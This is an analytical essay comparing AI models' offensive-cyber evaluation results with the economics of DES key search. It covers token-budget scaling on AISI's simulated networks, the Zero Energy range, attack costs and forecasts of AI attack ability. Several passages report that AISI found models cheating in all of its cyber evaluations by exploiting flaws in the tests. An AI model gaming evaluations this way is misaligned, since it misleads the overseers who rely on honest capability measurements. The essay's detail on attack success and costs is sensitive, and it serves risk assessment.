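Someone who attacks with an existing AI model pays for tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. A tester can limit the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, called a token budget, and see how far the model gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has published some of the most detailed results of this kind. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Its larger tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that take many steps to get through.

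### Seven models on two simulated networks

In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Each model worked on a 32-step range that simulates a company's network and a seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system. The researchers counted the steps each model completed at different token budgets.

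The number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the model needed no technical skill for this.

Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens on the company range, GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

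The industrial range was much harder. The newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past three.

### Why ten times the compute adds only a few steps

Ten times the computing lets a key-search machine try ten times as many keys. On the company range it added about six steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) puts its average at 16 steps with up to 100 million. That fits the 59% gain in the March study. With that gain, the average for a budget of B tokens is roughly

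9.8 + 5.8 × log10(B / 10 million).

| Computing used | Keys tried in a key search | Average steps completed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens, or one unit | 1 unit | 9.8 |
| 100 million tokens, or ten units | 10 units | 16 |
| 1 billion tokens, or a hundred units | 100 units | 21, if the trend continued |

Opus 4.6 completed about one step per million tokens over the first 10 million tokens, and about one step per 15 million over the next 90 million. In a key search, by contrast, every key takes the same amount of computation to try. If the formula held at larger budgets, Opus 4.6 would average all 32 steps only at about 67 billion tokens. That is far beyond the budgets AISI tested, so the figure only illustrates the shape of the curve.

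Part of the flattening probably comes from counting all steps equally. The best run completed 22 steps, which make up 69% of the total but only about 43% of the expert's time. If the model completed them in order, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. A model working at a steady pace would therefore seem to slow down in a count of steps.

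Steps also depend on one another, so a model that can't get past one may be unable to reach the later ones, whereas a key-search machine that fails on one key tries the next. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range because it got stuck on the parts that resemble an ordinary office network. AISI cautioned that this result was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

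### Long attempts and repeated attempts

A second study from March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, used capture-the-flag tasks. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran it in parallel, each with its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and reading the result. Both compressed the record of earlier work so that a model could keep track of a long attempt.

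In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI noted that the samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

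AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is six times the success rate for 25 times the budget. In a key search, 25 times the computing would make finding the key 25 times as likely, as long as the search covered only a small part of the possible keys.

An attacker could also divide the 50 million tokens into 25 short attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt. Compute would then work much as it does in a key search. But a 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts would gain nothing. An average success rate can combine easy and hard targets, as it does for passwords. The tasks that were solved only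 after 10 million tokens show that short attempts cannot always replace a long one.

#### When extra computing helps

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22%, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

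AISI suggested that compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Exhaustive search is the extreme case, because checking a key takes a single encryption and almost always gives a clear answer.

Defenders may gain less from extra spending than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a public set of attack tasks, with BOTS v1, in which models do the work of a company's security team. Success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using less money and fewer tokens than some other models, and spending more did not reliably improve results. One attack benchmark and one defence benchmark are too few to settle the question.

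That comparison measured the effect of spending by calculating how completed attempts would have scored under a smaller budget. The method keeps the model and the task the same, but it cannot show what a larger budget would have achieved. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain on Cybench because its original attempts had a low spending limit.

#### How many tokens a task needs

The July study also compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, those that take people longer needed more tokens. This helps explain the logarithmic curves. A test set usually includes tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to many hours, so with each tenfold increase in the token budget, models can complete another group of longer tasks and the score rises by a similar amount. The curve therefore partly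 reflects which tasks the testers chose, and the number of tokens needed to attack a particular target may not follow it.

AISI fitted a power law relating the tokens a task needs to the time it takes a person. The exponent was about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. The relationship is loose. AISI estimates, in a figure revised since March, that an expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step range, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per expert hour. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks, each estimated at more than eight hours, with at most 2.5 million tokens, or about 0.3 million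 per expert hour.

The 30-million-token threshold has no equivalent in key search, where half the budget gives half the chance of success. Every model would have failed to complete the range in a test with a budget of 20 million tokens.

The budget also affects how large the differences between models appear. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated pace of progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget.

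### Better models on the same budget

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6 with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 also gained roughly six steps from a tenfold increase in tokens, so the improvement over the two months between the models was about the same on this range as the gain from ten times the compute.

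Cheaper chips would deliver that gain far more slowly. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, a tenfold increase takes about five and a half years.

In May 2026 AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model completed the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete the industrial range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

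| Model | Token budget | Average steps of 32 | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%, and with 6 in 10, between 26% and 88%. These intervals overlap so much that luck could explain the improvement on the company network. The result on the industrial range is better evidence of progress, because the earlier version never completed it.

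The gains from better models and larger budgets are hard to separate completely. In a key search, doubling the speed of each chip has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and the two gains multiply. But a newer AI model both gets further with the same number of tokens and gains more from each additional token. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

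### The range that was meant to last

By late 2026 AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through the earlier ranges for models to find, but it put none in Zero Energy. The models' goal was to take control of the research part of the network, and they had to work out how.

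AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The figures in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
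|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, because a true success rate below about 78% would produce a perfect record less than one time in twenty.

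Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. AISI has not published a human expert's time on Zero Energy, so this result, unlike the earlier ones, can't be converted into hours of human work.

The speed of progress still surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so the models went from no successes to complete success within about four months. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Like the attack Claude found on HAWK, this is progress in finding a method, which the price of computing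 does not predict.

### What an attempt costs

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Of the measures used in these tests, this is the closest match to dollar-hours per key. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens, so it used at most 333 million tokens per success. A later version used at most 167 million. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on a harder range, using a median of 73 million tokens.

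Cost per success, unlike dollar-hours per key, depends on the budget. AISI found that it falls and then rises as the token limit increases, because almost no attempt succeeds with too few tokens, and with too many the tester keeps paying for attempts that have already gone wrong. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so its cost per success there can't be calculated.

| Test | Cost of one attempt |
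|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular, easier tasks, up to 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular, medium and most hard tasks | Up to $20 on average |
| Irregular, a few of the hardest tasks | Close to $100 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) |

EFF had to pay for its whole machine before it found a single key, but a buyer of tokens has no machine to build.

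Cheaper tokens explain little of the fall from $429 to $168. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 per hour and GPT-6.2 Astra about $11, but the newer model finished in about a third of the time. Its median figures work out at about $2.30 per million tokens. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests in March, any attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $1.20 per million. Prices per token vary between models, so this does not show a general rise, but these tests don't suggest that the best models' tokens were getting cheaper.

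*The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of reaching a given score has nevertheless fallen five- to tenfold a year. If Opus 4.6's tokens became ten times cheaper, an attacker spending the same amount could buy ten times as many and would get about six more steps on the company range. In a key search, the same price cut would let the attacker try ten times as many keys.

The price of computing matters most directly for attackers who can download a model, because they pay only for hardware and electricity. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading downloadable models did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

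### Defenders, safeguards and starting access

The ranges that Mythos Preview completed had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Zero Energy did have automated protection on its computers, but nobody was monitoring for intruders or responding to them, so the test did not measure whether the models could have escaped detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of attack ability should include active defenders.

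This omission could matter a lot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and using software weaknesses. On evasion, or avoiding detection, it rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's range was hardened too, and the same model got through it in every attempt it finished, but the two organisations used different targets and may define "hardened" differently.

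A setup mistake also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but at the start they could reach more of the internal systems than they should have. Thesis9 reports that AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Such a foothold can save time and money, as when RAND saw one AI model build on what a different model had already done to the same target. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, to measure each part of the attack separately.

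Zorz lists other ways the range differed from a real company. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. The missing updates and protection helped the models. The small size could have helped or hindered them, since it gave them less to search but also fewer ways in.

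AISI switched off the models' own cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results measure what the models can do without those safeguards. An attacker using the public version would first have to get past them, and the $168 does not include the cost of doing so.

Other choices probably made the scores too low. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the test's limits but might have succeeded with more time or tokens. A token cap also hid some of GPT-5.5's ability on the six longest capture-the-flag tasks. The model solved five of them every time with 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

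Cheating could instead raise scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test gets credit for a skill it may not have. A low score from a capped test is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability only if the testers have read the successful attempts and removed those that involved cheating.

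## Forecasts of AI attack ability and what the search record adds

Forecasts of AI attack ability go back only a few years, but the target dates of several have passed. Most predict the length of task a model will be able to complete or its score on a fixed test. Almost none predict a price, so we can't convert them to dollar-hours, but we can still compare them with what happened.

### How testers measure a time horizon

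A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI calculates it from its capture-the-flag tasks. The testers timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then run the model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The curve normally falls as tasks get longer, and the model's 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that was 16 minutes. Fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date gives a doubling time.

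By April 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the six that take eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at every length, its success curve does not fall to 80% within the range of the tasks, so its horizon depends on how the analyst extends the curve beyond the longest task. The uncertainty ranges for these two models therefore extend very high. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon at all.

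Testers of search machines could always set a harder problem by generating a longer key. RSA's contests could move from 56 bits to 64 and then 72, and the key length determined exactly how much harder each search was. A harder cyber test takes months to build, and its builders learn how hard it is only when AI models attempt it.

### The doubling estimates

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the figure in December, calls it an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded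 both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also said that its fitted curve was not a prediction, but readers are still likely to use a doubling time as one. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a doubling every 8 months gives about 28 minutes by mid-April 2026, and a doubling every 4.7 months gives about 42. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI put the best models at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit, three to four times as long as those projections. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out, which would exaggerate the miss. Even so, a threefold error in under seven months is large. Judging by the transistor record, a cost forecast would typically take about ten years to go that far wrong.

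Independent researchers have also estimated doubling times. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five sets of tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts on a 2026 study, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI compared its own trend with results on software tasks from METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon method.

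| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR software tasks, calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

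The doubling-time estimates for recent models are close together, but small differences compound quickly. Over a year, a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies the horizon by 4.3, and one of 4.2 months multiplies it by 7.2. AISI's trend was also about 60% steeper at its larger token budget, which would turn a 4.7-month doubling time into about 2.9 months.

Researchers disagree much more about how long a task AI models can complete than about how fast that length is growing. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at tasks of 6 minutes with a 50% success rate, while AISI put them at over an hour. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters later listed weaknesses in his work that may explain part of the gap. He had given models only one attempt at each task, and his estimates of how long the tasks take humans relied heavily on AI assistance instead of timed professionals. All his data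 on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. Early estimates of the cost of breaking DES differed in a similar way. Walter Tuchman's cost per key was 24 times Diffie and Hellman's, although most people in the argument expected computing to get cheaper at a similar pace.

### The 2025 survey

Expert surveys are easier to score. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 respondents forecast the best scores AI would reach on several tests by the end of 2025. One test was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means forecasters underestimated the gain.

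| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

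Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench more than on any of the other tests. They overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and were almost exactly right on two others, so they were not too cautious in general.

Individual forecasters show the same split. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. But two of them did worst on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-Bench Verified, each time because they predicted too much progress. The group's *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress in software, predicting 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Raising every AI forecast would therefore have fixed the cyber forecast but made some others worse. One test in one year is too little evidence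 to conclude that forecasters always underestimate cyber ability.

Extrapolating a smooth trend can also miss a sudden change. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on its hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. A curve fitted to the earlier scores could not have predicted this rise, because those scores had no upward slope.

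### Official forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published forecasts of how attackers would use AI, in which words such as "unlikely" stand for probability ranges. On the scale UK intelligence assessors use, "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35% chance.

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, judged that the more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025. Over the next two years, it expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving between computers on a network, and novices none. This seems to have been about right. GPT-4o averaged only 1.7 of 32 steps on AISI's company range in August 2024. RAND found that novices and technical users struggled with harder capture-the-flag tasks even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The NCSC had assumed no major AI breakthrough and warned that one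 could change its conclusions. Mythos Preview completed the company range three months after the two years ended.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, is harder to score. The NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would need to stay involved. Models have since taken over a hardened simulated network without human help, so the forecast was too cautious about what models can do. But it was about real attackers, and the evidence about them is weaker. The NCSC also never defined "advanced", so people can still argue about whether a particular attack counts, much as they argued about whether DES was safe from a "practical" attack.

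The NCSC also expected AI to make attacks more frequent by improving existing techniques instead of creating new ones, and this part of the same forecast has held up well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November 2026 the agency described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. The NCSC's 2025 assessment had also judged that technical surprise was likely, which is useful advice, but almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

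In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published in late September, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported two months later fits the warning's timing, but "transform" is too vague to judge whether the forecast came true.

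Some forecasts have no date. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI expected Zero Energy to challenge models "for a lot longer". That expectation was clearly wrong, but without a date we can't measure by how much. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* contains projections to 2028, which nobody can score yet.

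### Laboratories' risk thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It does not predict when models will reach them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that in February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the next level, Critical.

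A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results resemble the second case, although Zero Energy is a simulation.

Evidence on the first is mixed. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in September. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier, Elite. OpenAI nevertheless classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

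OpenAI's rule is to act when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a given level, which puts the burden of proof on people who think the danger has not arrived. This avoids a problem with the 1976 debate over DES, in which the Bureau's critics had to show that a search machine was affordable, and the Bureau could keep answering that it was not.

### Known keys and unknown work

Engineers have known the number of DES keys since 1975, so anyone who counts how many keys one chip tries in a second can calculate how long a million chips will take to try them all. The errors in the paper designs were all in prices and speeds.

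Nobody can count the steps needed to break into a particular network as they can for an exhaustive search. AISI's finding that tasks which take people longer also need more tokens comes closest, but it covers only tasks that some model had already solved, and AISI warned that the relationship could shift as models improve. AISI considers it an open question whether short, low-budget runs can predict what a model will do with a large budget, and it is developing methods for this. For exhaustive search, short runs predict the results of longer ones almost perfectly.

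Forecasting the cost of an AI attack is more like forecasting the cost of a SHA-1 collision than that of a DES key search, because the forecaster has to estimate the amount of work. Jesse Walker estimated how many steps a SHA-1 collision would take, and the 2017 attack needed 26 times as many. Forecasters of AI attacks have to make their estimates without the kind of published analysis that Walker could use.

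### Independent trials and long chains

Each key is a separate trial, but an attack on a network is usually a chain of dependent steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's company range does, and the model completes each with probability p. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is

p^32.

If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, p in this formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)².

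| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing, no second tries | Chance of finishing, one second try per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model that lacks a skill will probably fail the second time too. Still, they suggest why success can appear so suddenly. A model that improves from 90% to 98% on each step goes from almost always failing overall to succeeding about half the time. A similar effect may explain the jump on Irregular's hard tasks, many of which require a model to combine several weaknesses. If so, tracking success on single steps would give earlier warning than tracking completed attacks.

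The same calculation shows that the chance of finishing depends on how the attacker uses the computing. With a 90% chance of success at each step, retrying each failed step once would repeat at most a tenth of the steps, so it would add 10% or less to the computing and raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Doubling the computing to run a second complete attempt would raise it only to 7%. In a key search, by contrast, 10% more computing tests 10% more keys, however the attacker divides it up.

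### Checking whether an attack worked

A search machine can check almost at once whether a key is right. Some parts of an AI attack are nearly as easy to check, and AISI found that extra computing helps most there. It suspects that computing helps less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. These tests covered AI research rather than attacks, but an intruder's goals can be open-ended too. An intruder stealing a company's research has to recognise which files are valuable, whereas a capture-the-flag task tells the model what to look for.

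An AI model can pass a test by cheating, as AISI found in all its cyber evaluations, so even a clear pass can be misleading. Key search doesn't have this problem, because a key that decrypts the message is the right key however the machine found it.

### Paper designs, ranges and real networks

A simulated network leaves things out, as Wiener's paper design did. EFF's machine cost about 46 times as much per key as his estimate, or 24 times on materials alone. We know the gap because EFF built the machine and published its budget. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI attacks, such as the cost of breaking into the same network with and without defenders watching.

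The second-try calculation suggests that defenders could make a large difference. AISI's ranges did not penalise models for setting off alerts, so a model could fail a step and try again. If a failed step alerted a defender who then shut the intruder out, the attacker's chance of finishing at 90% per step would fall from 72% back to 3%. Key search has no equivalent, because trying a wrong key on an intercepted message alerts nobody.

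Some real networks are no harder to attack than a simulated range. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real organisations' systems. Martin reports that they mostly got in by basic means, including exposed passwords and other credentials. Zero Energy was probably better protected than many networks that criminals attack. Real networks may therefore be harder or easier to attack than simulated ones, whereas the gap between Wiener's design and EFF's machine came mostly from costs that small buyers could not avoid.

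### What defenders can do

A cipher designer can double the work of a brute-force search with almost no extra effort by adding one bit to the key, and an administrator can double a password guesser's work by raising bcrypt's cost setting. Most software weaknesses can't be countered this way. A patch fixes one weakness, and the attacker looks for another. Someone also has to write the patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, often while people are using the system.

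The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a weakness being disclosed and exploited had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large number that do not.

The contrast with ciphers is smaller in practice than in theory. A designer can easily add key bits when choosing a cipher, but replacing a cipher that thousands of organisations use takes years. Many applications still relied on DES eight years after EFF's machine found its first key. In both cases, defenders were slow mainly because many separate organisations had to change their systems; computing costs mattered little.

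Defenders can also search their own software for weaknesses with the same models that attackers use, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding them. One patch from the software maker can then protect every customer who installs it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to give water utilities, local governments, community banks and others subsidised access to its cyber tools. The money also covers training and support, but half of it would pay for about three million runs at $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy. These organisations will probably be limited more by a shortage of staff who can act on the findings than by the cost of computing.

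David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker's model can try something risky and move on if it fails, but the same mistake by a defender's model may shut down a hospital's records system, so somebody has to approve the defending model's changes. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin.

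### The case for compute as a guide

Good evidence supports using compute as a guide to attack ability. On AISI's simulated networks, results kept improving as the token budget grew. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. Compute can also replace human expertise. RAND reports that people with no cyber expertise can now use AI agents to solve the capture-the-flag tasks that had defeated novices and technical users in 2025.

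Compute may also help to explain the jumps. Better models come partly from more training compute, so spending on computing can buy a better method as well as more attempts, whereas faster chips never gave anyone a new way to search DES keys. If training compute is the main reason models improve, total spending on AI is a better guide than the price of a token. But a forecaster would still need to know how much attack ability a given increase in training compute adds, and the trends AISI has measured since 2025 have not been steady enough to estimate this.

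The analogy with exhaustive search works best for attacks on many poorly protected targets. An attacker who tries one known weakness on ten thousand organisations makes almost independent trials, each quick to check, and halving the cost of a trial doubles the number the same budget will buy. The attacks the NCSC described in November fit this pattern. The NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but increased speed, scale and persistence and reduced costs. As with passwords, returns should diminish as the easiest targets run out.

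### The case for human and organisational limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the argument does not depend on AI having small effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more investment in society's resilience.

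Events since April 2026 give this view some support. Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a small company network in April, but the NCSC dates the marked rise in real AI-assisted attacks to September. Attackers first needed software to run the models and cheap access to them. The NCSC pointed to the wide availability of attack frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. However, five months is a short delay, and AISI found that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The delay may therefore reflect when attackers could get a capable model more than how long they took to reorganise.

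Human limits also slow defenders. As machines for searching DES keys became cheaper, the danger grew because organisations were slow to change. If criminals can adopt AI in months while hospitals and utilities need years to replace old systems, organisational limits will make AI attacks more damaging. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience is compatible with this, but their claim that institutions set the pace does not by itself give a reason to expect less harm.
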